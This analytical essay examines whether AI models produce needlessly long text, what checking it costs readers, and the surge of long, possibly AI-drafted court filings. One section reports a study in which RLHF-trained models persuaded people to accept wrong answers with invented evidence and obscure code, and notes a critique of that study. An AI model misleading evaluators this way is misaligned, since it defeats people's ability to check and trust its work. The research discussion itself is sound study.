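A model's offer to draft a letter to the client shows that it can write one, but not that the bank needs it. A model can make a similar offer after almost any answer, so the offer alone is weak evidence that the work is worth doing. This is an inference, not a measured result, and models may turn out to make such offers more often where they are useful.

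Repeated revision has been tested, and the text does not always keep changing. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, had GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts of scientific papers ten times each. They fitted this curve to the average share of the text that changed in each round, with t starting at zero:

share changed ≈ 0.0585 × exp(−0.923t) + 0.0070

The first revision changed about 6.5% of the text, and the fourth changed about 1%, close to the floor of 0.7%. A Gemini model compared versions of ten abstracts from a run with less random variation and chose the final version every time.

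However, the model still altered 44% of the abstracts in the tenth round, though only slightly. It had returned 94% of them unchanged in at least one round, including 19 of the 50 that it later changed again. A single unchanged draft is therefore weak evidence that the model has finished, but the shrinking size of the changes is a usable sign of when to stop. The officer can see this by comparing drafts, without asking the model's opinion.

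Wu and colleagues told the model to write concisely, keep every claim and number, and return only the revised abstract, which made this result more likely. An officer who keeps asking for a more thorough memo leaves the model much freer to add text.

Text can stop changing and still be wrong. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) had models revise their answers to test questions up to five times and found that the gains leveled off immediately. It recommends independent attempts or outside checks instead. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a likely reason: if the critique shares the draft's misconception, the revision may only rephrase the error.

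Some models will declare that they have finished if given a way to do so. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models rewrite their own system prompts and gave them a tool for announcing that no further change would help. Each model had nine runs, normally of up to 20 rounds. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 announced that they were done in every run, and Opus usually did so within three rounds. GPT-4o announced that it was done in only one of its nine runs. Stroganov extended one GPT-4o run by hand, and it reached 101 rounds of elaboration.

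Whether a model stopped revising generally depended more on the model than on the goal Stroganov gave it. Grok-4 was an exception. It tended to stop when it had no assigned goal or was asked to make itself happier, but not when asked to create a better version of itself. This pattern is consistent with stopping being a learned habit that differs between developers and can depend on how the request is phrased. No outside standard defined a good enough prompt, so it is as possible that Claude stopped too soon as that GPT-4o went on too long. The results also may not carry over to professional work, since revising a system prompt is quite different from revising a client memo.

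Reviews raise a further problem because a request to find faults presupposes that there are some. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tests whether models can tell that a document is out of date, and scores each finding by the reason the model gives, because a model can easily flag the right document for the wrong reason. A model asked for a tenth review of a sound memo would plausibly report a tenth set of faults, but this too has been argued and not measured.

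### How much of the claim survives

A model's decision to stop or continue gives some indication of whether more text would help. Unusually long reasoning can be a sign of a wrong answer, and a revision that changes only a few commas suggests that another round will add little. Recent models are also reasonably good at spotting obvious padding.

The claim holds better for text that is accurate, new and useful to someone else. If the officer has not explained why they are asking, the model can at best stop where a typical person asking the same question would want it to. The officer cannot infer from where it stopped that the next paragraph would have wasted their time, or that the last one was worth checking. Explaining the purpose should help, but the experiments on judges and revision do not measure by how much.

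Researchers could test whether a model can tell when more text stops helping by giving it the same question with several stated purposes and letting it choose where to stop. They would then have it continue past that point, and ask people who had to act on the answers to record how long each passage took to check and whether it changed their decision. If the stopping point varied with the purpose, and the passages beyond it rarely changed a decision, users could reasonably take the end of an answer as a sign that more text would not help with that kind of work.

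## What extra text costs the person who reads it

If where a model stops doesn't show whether more text would help, a compliance officer has to judge that from the text itself. In experiments, longer text made people more confident in an answer without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Extra claims also take time to check, often from someone who didn't ask for the text.

### Longer explanations and readers' confidence

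In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people in the United States to estimate how likely a model's answers were to be correct. Each person saw 40 questions with the model's answers and explanations. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers chose questions across the whole range of the models' confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time.

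In the first experiment, 122 people read explanations in each model's default style and tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. Given one right and one wrong answer, they would have rated the right one as more likely to be correct about 59% or 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The probabilities the models assigned to their answers would have ranked the right one higher 75% to 78% of the time, so they contained useful information about the models' reliability that readers could not get from the explanations.

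The other 179 people read explanations in nine styles, which combined three levels of stated confidence with three lengths. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The briefest explanations had about nine words and gave only the answer and a statement of confidence such as "I am not sure".

Steyvers and colleagues found that people were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those with no explanation. People read roughly ten times as many words with long explanations as with none, but their judgment didn't improve. They rated the right answer above the wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with none, and the researchers found moderate evidence that the true difference is zero.

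The researchers simulated a system whose explanations said "I am not sure" only when the model assigned its answer a low probability, and participants' ratings then tracked correctness more closely. The participants' own answers to the exam questions did not improve, because they didn't know enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one.

The participants' lack of knowledge limits what the experiment can show about professionals. They gave the same answer as the model 82% of the time, and when they overruled it, they were right less often than the model had been (33% against 39%). A compliance officer who knows the rule might catch a false step in a long explanation that these readers missed. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better, but self-rated knowledge is a poor substitute for training. The experiment also used old models, and even its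 long explanations were much shorter than the officer's one-page answer.

### Length bias in expert readers

Experts can also mistake length for quality. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) tested this at NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine-learning conference. They padded ten reviews of submitted papers by hand, for example by repeating the summary in other sections or copying in the paper's abstract. The average review grew from 268 words to 755 with no new content. They then showed 458 of the conference's reviewers either an original or a padded review, along with the paper it concerned.

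The padded reviews scored 0.56 points higher on a seven-point scale. Among the 124 participants who oversaw other reviewers at the conference, the gap was 0.39 points, though with so few people the difference between the groups may be due to chance. Padding had the largest effect on ratings of whether the review covered everything it should, raising them by 0.83 points on a five-point scale. A supervisor could similarly mistake the nine-page memo's closing summary and page of background for signs that the bank had considered everything.

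The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* also favored longer answers, but a model had rewritten those answers and may have added useful analysis. Goldberg and colleagues rule out added substance more firmly, so their study is better evidence that expertise does not remove length bias. However, their participants only had to rate a review. A scientist using the review to revise a paper would probably notice that half of it was repetition.

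Length was once a reasonable rule of thumb for judging a document, because a person had to write every word and a long document was at least evidence of effort. *On the peer review reports* (2023) found that journal articles with longer reviews later received more citations. This fits the idea that a reviewer who writes more has usually read the paper more carefully, though it does not prove that the longer reviews were better.

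Drafting tools make a thorough-looking document weaker evidence that its sender was thorough. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) studied applications on an online job platform before and after language models became available. In the earlier period, applicants who put in more effort sent stronger applications. Among applications written with the platform's AI tool, those that took more effort tended to be weaker, although applications written with the tool were stronger on average than the earlier ones at every level of effort. The study measured the applications' strength, not their length, but the same problem applies when readers judge a sender's thoroughness by how thorough a document looks.

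### Wrong answers that persuade

Training could also make wrong answers harder to recognize. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared two small models before and after RLHF. In a reading test, 35 people had three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens. In a programming test, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run it. The table shows how often people accepted wrong answers.

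| | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model fitted to the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

RLHF barely improved the models' actual accuracy. The students spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds, compared with 540 before), so they weren't checking less carefully. After training, the reading model defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but still passed the simple tests people tried. These experiments did not test the effect of length.

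In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original paper's code and concluded that much of its result may be due to major bugs. In the reading test, the reward model scored answers without seeing the passage, and the language model saw only the beginning, which usually didn't contain enough information to answer the question. A model trained this way can't learn to answer correctly, so the easiest way to raise its score is to make its answers sound convincing.

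When they corrected these problems in one of the reading setups, accuracy rose above 70% during training. They had also switched to a newer model and changed the prompts, so the fixes may not explain the whole increase. They did not repeat the tests on people or retrain the programming model. The original team replied that it had deliberately withheld the passage to imitate people who have no time to read a long source.

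The critique greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models more misleading, but it doesn't change how people judged the answers. Under time pressure, they accepted between 30% and 47% of the wrong answers even before RLHF, and more when the answers were better argued. The original team's reply is also somewhat persuasive for professional work, because a rater who scores the compliance memo without looking up the rule has much the same information as that reward model.

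### The cost of checking

The checking cost of a text is the time and skill a person needs to read it and verify what it says. Suppose the officer's one-page answer contains 10 claims that need checking and the nine-page memo contains 50. Each check takes three minutes, and 2% of claims are wrong (all numbers invented). The chance that a text with n claims contains at least one error is:

1 − 0.98ⁿ

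| | 10 claims | 50 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Time to check every claim | 30 minutes | 150 minutes |
| Average number of wrong claims | 0.2 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one wrong claim | 18% | 64% |
| The same, if checking catches 80% of errors | 4% | 18% |

Checking the extra 40 claims takes the officer two hours. If the officer catches four out of five errors, the checked memo is about as likely to contain an error as the unchecked one-page answer.

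If the officer has only half an hour, they can check every claim in the one-page answer but only 10 of the 50 in the memo. The chance that at least one of the 40 unchecked claims is wrong is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or 55%. The officer could do better by checking the ten claims that the decision depends on, but would have to read the memo first to find them.

The formula assumes that one wrong claim doesn't make another more likely. This is often unrealistic because a model that misreads a rule will probably get several related claims wrong. As an extreme case, suppose claims come in groups of five that are either all right or all wrong, and 2% of groups are wrong. The memo then has ten groups, and its chance of containing an error falls from 64% to 18%. The one-page answer has two groups and a 4% chance. The average number of wrong claims stays the same, because fewer answers contain errors but those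 that do contain at least five.

The calculation also treats every claim as equally likely to be wrong and equally important. Some of the memo's extra claims may be well-known background that the model rarely gets wrong. An error in the comparison with two other countries would not change what the bank does with this client, though it could embarrass the officer who filed the memo.

Three minutes is a plausible time for checking a simple factual claim. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 people in five groups of 16 judged whether difficult claims based on Wikipedia were true. Those given ten relevant Wikipedia paragraphs took 2.53 minutes per claim and were right 73% of the time. A legal or medical claim could take much longer, especially if the reader has to find the source.

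An obvious way to reduce the cost is to have a model do the checking. People who read a short explanation from ChatGPT instead of the Wikipedia paragraphs took only 1.01 minutes per claim and were right 74% of the time. But the result depended on whether the explanation was correct:

| | Explanation correct | Explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
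| ChatGPT explanation | 87% | 35% |

When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than those who saw only the claim. They also spent about as long on wrong explanations as on correct ones, which suggests they didn't notice the difference. Giving people both the explanation and the paragraphs reduced this overreliance, but they were no more accurate than with the paragraphs alone.

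ChatGPT's explanations, generated by GPT-3.5, gave the wrong verdict on 22% of the claims. A current model would probably be wrong less often and so be more useful for checking claims. Its remaining errors could still be hard to catch, because readers who have often found it right have less reason to look closely. Si and colleagues tested only lay readers on general knowledge, so professionals checking claims in their own field might do better.

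### How the cost moves from the writer to the reader

Before language models, writing a nine-page memo took longer than reading it, so the writer had a reason to keep it short. With a model, the writer can produce the same memo in a minute or two, but a colleague needs as long as before to read and check it.

The officer could check the memo before sending it, but would then take on much of the work, and might find the checking harder than if they had written the memo themselves. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) suggests that people who let a model write first may understand the task less well and so need more time later to judge AI-generated text. The paper offers this as an interpretation of its results and did not measure it directly.

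A long analysis can also tire the person who asked for it. In *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (2026), people prepared for a professional task with different kinds of AI help. The AI improved the quality of their preparation, but no version made the work feel easier than reading the case file without AI. People who received a full AI analysis at the start rated the work as taking the most effort. Those who could choose which questions to pursue, and so received the text gradually, found it less demanding. Some of the extra effort may therefore come from getting all the text at once.

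If the officer does not check the memo, whoever receives it has to do all the extra work. For *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) asked Microsoft employees what they considered good and bad practice when a colleague uses AI on work that reaches them. In response, 187 people (18.9%) described extra work that senders had left for them, which meant verifying claims, cutting through unnecessary volume, or redoing what they could have asked a model to do themselves. One complained of putting more effort into understanding such material than the sender had put into creating it.

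Fourteen people objected to colleagues who sent unreviewed text with a note asking the recipient to verify it, because this left the recipient to do the sender's checking. The 18.9% is not an estimate of how often any of this happens, since respondents were asked about good and bad practice and all worked for one technology company. Choudhuri and colleagues show that the complaint is familiar to many of these workers, and that unnecessary length is only part of it.

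A 2025 survey by BetterUp, a coaching company, and Stanford University's Social Media Lab asked US desk workers about "workslop", the researchers' word for AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks the substance to move a task forward. According to Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds*, 40% of the 1,150 respondents said they had encountered it in the previous month. They reported spending an average of 1 hour and 56 minutes on each instance. The researchers put the cost at $186 a month for each affected worker, or about $9 million a year for a company with 10,000 employees, 40% of them affected.

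The workers estimated these figures themselves, and BetterUp has a commercial interest in the problem. Its *Workslop is the new busywork. And it's costing millions* presents the results and then promotes the company's platform as a way to get more from AI. Workslop also covers more than excess length, since the same page lists "overly tightened summaries" among its examples.

In *Is there an AI workslop problem?*, Collins (2025) points out a more basic weakness in the survey. It asked about unhelpful or careless work that respondents believed a colleague had produced with AI, but not how much time they would have lost to the same colleagues without AI, or how much time good AI-generated work had saved them. People who send careless AI-generated reports might have written careless reports anyway.

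Alex Liebscher of BetterUp, one of the researchers, told the journalist Katie Jacobs that the nearly two hours per instance was only about 20 minutes more than if the sender had not used AI. If so, AI accounts for about a sixth of the time. The monthly cost attributable to AI would fall from $186 to about $32, and the annual cost for the large company from $9 million to about $1.5 million. Most of the original figure would be the cost of dealing with poor work in general.

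### Cheap drafting as a rival explanation

Even if models had no length bias, they would probably increase the amount of text people have to read, because many drafts that aren't worth an hour of someone's time are worth writing and sending if they take five minutes. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025), a conceptual essay, describes teams that generate dozens of drafts before choosing one, while human work shifts from writing to verifying.

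Suppose a bank officer could send ten documents this week, worth 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100 minutes of the officer's time (all numbers here are invented). Writing one by hand takes an hour, so only the four worth more than an hour are worth writing. With a model, each takes five minutes, so the officer sends all ten. A colleague needs 30 minutes to read and check each document, or 45 if the model's wordiness makes it 50% longer.

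| | Written by hand | Concise model | Wordy model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents sent | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Officer's time | 4 hours | 50 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Colleague's time | 2 hours | 5 hours | 7.5 hours |
| Total time | 6 hours | 5 hours 50 minutes | 8 hours 20 minutes |

With the concise model, the total time hardly changes, but the colleague now spends most of it. No document is longer than it would have been by hand, so excess length cannot have caused this shift. The wordy model adds another two and a half hours, which correcting length bias could remove. The example leaves out what the colleague gains from the six extra documents. If they are useful, the additional reading may be worth it.

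The officer has little reason to consider the three extra hours, because a colleague spends them. The same can happen outside a company, as when a lawyer's longer filing takes up the time of the judge and the opposing side.

Workplaces can also add to the volume. Liebscher told Jacobs that indiscriminate encouragement of AI use was one of the strongest predictors of who produces workslop. Some of the Microsoft employees blamed employers that require or reward AI use.

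A complaint about long AI-generated documents is weak evidence of length bias, because the sender may have asked for a document nobody needed and passed it on unread. A company could separate the two causes by switching only some teams to a more concise model. If length bias were the main cause, those teams' documents should get shorter and take less time to check. If easy drafting were the main cause, colleagues would still receive about as many documents as before, and much of the extra reading would remain.

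## Long filings in courts and legal practice

A company can tell its staff to send fewer and shorter documents, but a court must generally deal with whatever the parties file. In 2026, judges in several countries complained that filings had become far too long, and many suspected that AI was the cause.

In Denmark, the complaint is largely about lawyers. Jacob Waage, chief judge of the district court in Frederiksberg, said that a party in a small civil case, such as one over a defective car, should need three or four pages to set out its claims and arguments. He now sees such documents run to as many as 120 pages, with long summaries of judgments, references to the EU's Court of Justice and surveys of human rights law (Colliander, 2026, *120 sidor om en trasig bil*). Johann Herzog, an appeal judge on the board of the Danish judges' association, said that the trend is the same in every court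 in the country. A hearing that used to take one day can now take a day and a half.

Neither judge can prove that AI is the cause. Herzog thinks it likely because law firms are investing heavily in AI tools. Waage has seen filings in which the sender forgot to delete the chatbot's words, including one that began by restating the user's question about money lost at a casino. Such slips are most common among people who represent themselves, but Waage has seen them from lawyers too. These slips show that some people paste AI text into their filings, but not that AI made the filings longer. The 120-page figure is also the top of the range, and neither judge gave an average.

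A Florida family lawyer who wanted a judge removed from a divorce case asked the state's Fourth District Court of Appeal to step in when the judge stayed on. Three appeal judges refused in September, calling her filings excessively long and unfocused, with "gibberish" that seemed to come from AI. They gave her ten days to explain, without using AI, why they should not sanction her. She responded with 82 pages, and in October they referred her to the Florida Bar for possible discipline, as Colliander (2026) reports in *Domstol sågade advokatens "AI-skräp"*.

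Wilkins (2026) reports in *Judges Warn That AI-Generated Lawslop Is Getting So Bad* that the lawyer told the news site Law.com she does not use AI to generate court filings. The appeal judges wrote that her 82 pages avoided the question. Those pages are poor evidence about AI because, if she followed the judges' order, she wrote them all herself.

Most American court scandals over AI have involved invented cases, but her office has stressed that the September criticism did not involve any. She later admitted that a trial court filing had attributed a long, inaccurate quotation to the appeals court, and blamed human error and time pressure.

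In British Columbia, a man representing himself told Justice Susan Griffin of the Court of Appeal that he had used AI to prepare his submissions. Griffin replied in an October ruling that judges "cannot provide an unlimited audience" for irrelevant AI-generated submissions and will not always have time to explain why an argument is baseless. Her concern was the workload, and Mach (2026) notes in *Courts 'cannot provide an unlimited audience' to AI filings* that she identified no specific AI errors in the case. She described a growing number of filings as "unduly lengthy and verbose" and incomprehensible, and suspected that AI had written at least some of them.

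### Why length does particular harm in court

A colleague can stop reading an unnecessary memo, but Herzog explained that a Danish court must generally rule on every legal issue the parties raise, so each added argument means more preparation and a longer hearing. As an invented example, a judge with 120 hearing days a year could hear 120 one-day cases, but only 80 if each case took a day and a half, even if the disputes were no harder. The real loss of hearing capacity is probably smaller, because Herzog said only that hearings can take that long. But Danish courts have little time to spare. In the first half of 2025, district court civil cases that went to a full hearing took just over 23 months on average.

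The opponent also has to read and answer each argument, since one left unanswered might succeed. In Bloomberg Law's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*, Denver lawyer Kristin White says employment claims brought by self-represented people cost about 10% to 15% more to defend than typical ones. She attributes this to larger settlement demands, more motions and bigger disputes over the exchange of evidence. She suspects that most of these opponents use AI, but self-represented people could raise costs even if they didn't use it.

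Long filings can hurt the person who files them too. Herzog warned that a client's most important arguments may get lost among the minor ones, and that lawyers must cut whatever doesn't matter to the case. A weak argument can also damage the lawyer's credibility. The Florida lawyer claimed that the trial judge had mocked her by mispronouncing her name, and cited misspellings in an unofficial transcript as evidence. The appeal judges found that the transcript misspelled her name nine times, but the names of nine other people 61 times. Because she had said that she checked every word she filed, they wrote that she seemed to be admitting she had knowingly made a false claim.

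### Whether filings have become longer

The best data are counts of the documents in each case rather than their pages. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examines more than 4.5 million non-prisoner civil cases in US federal courts. People representing themselves were involved in about 11% of cases from 2005 to 2022 and 16.8% by the 2025 fiscal year.

Shah and Levy also counted docket entries, the items a court records as a case proceeds, in 54 of the 94 federal districts. The table shows the average number of entries in a case's first 180 days.

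| | Before generative AI | Second quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-represented cases | 16.9 | 23.3 |
| Simpler types, such as civil rights | 16.4 | 24.3 |
| More complex types, such as patents | 19.0 | 19.2 |
| Cases with lawyers | 18.2 | 22.5 |

Cases with lawyers also generated more entries, so self-represented cases don't account for all of the growth. Total entries from self-represented cases rose by 158% per court. Entries per case rose by 38%, so the number of cases must have risen by about 87% (2.58 / 1.38 = 1.87). More of the extra work therefore came from additional cases than from additional activity within each one.

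Counts of docket entries cannot show whether filings have become longer, because an entry can be a two-line scheduling order or a 100-page motion. In Law360's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Shah said only that "maybe the cases themselves have more pages". Researchers could find out by comparing the page counts of electronic filings from before and after 2022 in the same kinds of case. Until someone does, the evidence on length is mainly what judges and lawyers have noticed.

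Shah and Levy also found that the share of self-represented federal cases ending within 180 days stayed in its pre-pandemic range, so more paperwork hasn't visibly slowed these cases yet. This doesn't contradict Herzog, who was talking about the length of hearings in another country.

Shah and Levy do not claim to have proved that AI caused the increase in cases. A comparison with prisoners, who usually have little access to chatbots, makes AI a more likely explanation. In *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026) found that self-representation outside prison rose 6.6 percentage points relative to prisoners' petitions in 89 districts. Allowing for an earlier upward trend reduced the estimate to 5.7 points. The comparison rules out causes that affected both groups equally, but not causes that affected people outside prison more, as a rise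 in lawyers' fees might have. Zhang and colleagues work for micro1, which publishes AI benchmarks, but their court figures do not depend on those benchmarks.

AI is a less plausible explanation for some other increases because of their timing. Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts* reports that civil cases in US state courts rose from 11.3 million in 2022 to 12.5 million in 2023, and that court administrators don't know whether AI was responsible. AI was probably not the main reason, since Shah and Levy detected AI text in only 1% of a sample of 2023 federal complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit.

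Danish court delays also began too early for AI to have caused them. In January 2023, six weeks after ChatGPT's release, the Danish Bar Council wrote to members of parliament that court processing times had grown in recent years (Advokatrådet, 2023).

### How many filings contain AI text

Estimates of how many filings contain AI text depend heavily on the detector and its settings. In November 2026, Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* described a study of complaints in four state courts. In Santa Clara County, California, the share of examined complaints that showed signs of AI drafting rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. Yet one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same 2026 complaints, depending on its settings.

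AI-generated text is hard to detect in legal writing because lawyers use a narrow vocabulary and repeat standard passages, which leaves fewer clues about who or what wrote the text. To calibrate the detectors, the Stanford researchers used filings they could be confident AI had helped write, taken from a public database of cases in which judges had caught parties citing nonexistent authorities. They then estimated what share of new filings looked more like these than like filings from before ChatGPT.

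This makes the one-third estimate more credible than the raw detector results, and the researchers describe their method as conservative. But the reference filings came from people careless enough to cite cases that don't exist. The method could miss filings by people who edit a model's draft closely, because their text may look quite different.

Shah and Levy ran Pangram, a commercial detector of AI text, on 1,600 federal complaints. It flagged 18% of those from early 2026 but only one of the 800 from 2019 to 2022, so false alarms cannot explain much of the increase. The test did not measure how much AI text the detector missed. Most of the available complaints came from lawyers, so the 18% figure may be too low for people representing themselves.

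Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects to relying on detectors at all. It cites research showing that detectors disproportionately flagged the writing of non-native English speakers, and a study in which paraphrasing AI text cut detection accuracy from 70.3% to 4.6%. The single false alarm in 800 partly answers the concern about false flags for complaints drafted mainly by lawyers, but it is little evidence about complaints from people writing in a second language.

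Even with a perfect detector of AI-written text, researchers would have to compare the lengths of similar filings written with and without AI to show that AI had made filings longer.

### Model habit, cheap drafting and the person filing

Filings may be long because models write too much, because drafting takes almost no effort, or because people choose to file more than they need to, and each cause needs a different remedy.

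The best evidence of how much length models add by habit comes from Drozdov and colleagues' legal questions, where Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers averaged more than four times the length of the attorneys'. At that ratio, a four-page document would grow to about 17 pages. Waage's worst example ran to 120 pages, at least 30 times as long as it should have been. The comparison is rough because answering a legal question differs from drafting a court filing, but the model's wordiness alone probably can't explain 120 pages. Someone probably also asked for more sections, pasted in more material or accepted more of the model's suggestions.

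Language models can encourage more filings. FindLaw notes that they can offer self-represented people "options for motion practice" they might never have thought of. Such suggestions add to the paperwork, but they may also tell people something they needed to know.

Zhang and colleagues' economic model shows how cheap drafting could affect the decision to sue. A person with a legal claim chooses the best of three options:

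- hire a lawyer: chance of winning with a lawyer × value of the claim − lawyer's fee
- file alone: chance of winning alone × value of the claim − cost of drafting
- drop the claim: 0

Suppose a person has a claim worth $20,000, a lawyer charges $15,000, and the chance of winning is 60% with a lawyer and 10% without (all numbers invented). Hiring a lawyer is worth $12,000 − $15,000, or −$3,000. If drafting takes effort worth $3,000, filing alone is worth $2,000 − $3,000, or −$1,000, so the person doesn't sue. If a chatbot reduces the effort to $600, filing alone is worth $1,400 and the person sues, although the chance of winning is still 10%. The calculation leaves out what the case costs the court and the other side.

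Robert Buckland, a former UK lord chancellor, said in September that having to pay a lawyer to write submissions used to limit how long-winded they were. In *UK judges urged to apply costs regime to limit AI slop litigation* (So, 2026), he adds that a machine has no instinctive sense that an argument is not worth making. A lawyer who has that sense can still delete such arguments, so one who signs a 120-page filing has chosen to leave them in. Someone without legal training may not know which arguments are weak.

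Some people also file far more documents than any habit of the model would explain. A lawyer told Futurism about a couple who used AI and sent as many as 12 near-identical filings a day, demanding judgment and sanctions against all the lawyers. In November, the same Florida appeal court prohibited a disbarred lawyer from filing his own papers in his case. Hill (2026) reports in *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says* that he had allegedly "flooded" a trial court with documents, many of them AI-generated. A more concise model would have made each document shorter, but it would not necessarily have reduced the number that the couple or the disbarred lawyer filed.

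Lawyers can also make cases bigger and more expensive without AI. In Norway, Fredrik Sejersted, who heads the office that represents the state in civil cases, complains that too many lawyers spend too many hours on each case at too high a rate. Andersen (2026) reports in *Regeringsadvokaten slår larm* that firms are assigning ever larger teams and that hourly rates of around 3,000 Norwegian kroner have doubled in a short time. A large team that bills by the hour has little financial reason to write a short filing, with or without AI.

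### The case for more filings

For people who cannot afford a lawyer, a chatbot may be the only practical way to bring a claim. In 404 Media's *People Using AI to Represent Themselves in Court Are Clogging the System*, Levy says models have lowered the cost of entering the courts, and calls the net benefit to society an open question. AI-assisted filings may also be easier to understand than what these people would have written alone. *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (2026) reports that Judge Braswell and many of her colleagues find AI-assisted cases easier to rule on, even though the surge may be adding to their work.

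The evidence that AI helps people win is weaker. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) used three features of writing style to flag complaints that AI had probably helped draft, then compared them with other complaints filed by self-represented litigants in the same period. The comparison covers civil rights cases and a mixed group of claims under federal statutes, and excludes complaints on standard court forms.

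| | AI-flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.01 | 4.40 |
| Apparently first-time plaintiffs | 79.4% | 70.2% |
| Dismissed | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Won, among cases with a clear judgment | 6.4% | 8.4% |

Flagged complaints cited more law, but courts dismissed them more often. The difference in win rates could easily be due to chance, since only 47 flagged cases had a clear judgment. Many recent cases were also still open, so quick dismissals were overrepresented among those that had ended. Cohen-Sasson suggests that models may add citations without supplying the specific facts a complaint needs, and that easier drafting may lead people to file weaker claims. A model that agrees too readily with its user could also make a weak claim seem stronger.

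These results do not show that AI made anyone's chances worse. Self-represented plaintiffs in federal courts lost 96% of the time between 1998 and 2017, according to ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*. Shah and Levy also found that the outcomes of self-represented cases barely changed overall, with judges dismissing about 60% before generative AI and 63% after.

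Cohen-Sasson points out that if twice as many people sue and the same small share win, the number who win also doubles. Being heard can also matter to people who lose. But the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver fell from 42.3% before ChatGPT's release to 35.9% after it, which suggests that people who could not afford the filing fee are not the main beneficiaries.

Access to justice is a good reason for courts to accept more filings, but a weaker reason to accept unnecessarily long ones. Someone with a valid claim over a defective car gains nothing from 116 extra pages, which may make the strongest point harder to find.

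### What courts have tried

The most direct remedy is a limit on length. Denmark's Supreme Court recommends that lawyers write no more than 10 to 20 pages. The lower courts have no such guideline, but Herzog says judges have discussed following the Supreme Court's example. A limit would shorten a 120-page filing whether the cause was a model, a large legal team or an overanxious lawyer, so nobody would need to prove who or what wrote the text.

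A page limit does not restrict the number of filings, so it would have done little about the couple who sent 12 a day. It could also force a party to cut a necessary argument in a complicated case, unless the judge can allow exceptions. Cutting a filing to 20 pages takes judgment about what matters, which a person without a lawyer may lack. A model could help, but that person would still have to decide whether to trust its choices.

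Courts can also make the person responsible for a wasteful filing pay for it. Buckland argues that English courts need no special rule for AI, because their existing rules allow costs orders for unreasonable conduct. He suggests telling the parties at the start that they may use AI, but must check their documents for accuracy, remove irrelevant or repetitive material, and may have to pay for any unreasonable expense they cause. He would treat someone who innocently believes a chatbot's mistake more leniently than someone who keeps relying on a case after learning that it doesn't exist.

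Existing penalties offer limited guidance on length. In a Canadian immigration case described on Mondaq, the court awarded special costs because a lawyer had submitted nonexistent or inaccurately cited cases and was not fully open about using AI. A Swedish district court cut a lawyer's fee and described the filings as "AI slop", but that lawyer had cited four invented Supreme Court judgments. Courts can establish that a case does not exist more easily than they can establish that a genuine argument was not worth making.

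Costs orders come after the judge and the opponent have read the long filing. They may deter a law firm from submitting another one, but they have less effect on someone who can't pay.

Florida's appeal courts have gone further and restricted who may file. In May, one panel barred a self-represented person from filing anything more unless a Florida lawyer signs it. *Florida Panel Says ADA Doesn't Entitle Pro Se Filer To Use AI* (Perez, 2026) reports that the earlier filings contained misleading arguments and false citations. In July, another panel found a self-represented woman's brief full of "nonsense" arguments and ordered her to explain why it should not bar her too (Mealey's, *Panel Affirms $65K Attorney Fee And Costs Award*, 2026). Requiring a lawyer's signature brings back the expense that AI had removed, so it will probably reduce the number of filings. It may also keep out a valid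 claim from someone who can't find a lawyer willing to sign.

Other proposals would help courts handle more filings instead of discouraging them. Cohen-Sasson recommends training court staff and sorting cases early. Shah and Levy suggest sending simple cases to more junior judges, or relaxing the interim guidance that stops federal judges from using AI to draft opinions. Sejersted wants judges to control cases more firmly. If a judge tells the parties early which issues matter, they have less reason to write about the others.

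## Longer records and reports in medicine and finance

Medical researchers have compared how long documents were with and without AI, and how much time people spent on them. This comparison is still missing for court filings. It is possible in medicine because a hospital's electronic record system stores every message and note, and logs when a clinician opens one, starts writing and finishes. For banks' reports to financial regulators, the evidence on AI consists mostly of warnings.

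### Draft replies to patients

Many hospitals let patients message their doctors online. Epic, which sells electronic record systems, offers a tool that drafts a reply to each message, usually within a minute. The doctor sees the message and the draft, then either edits the draft or starts from a blank reply.

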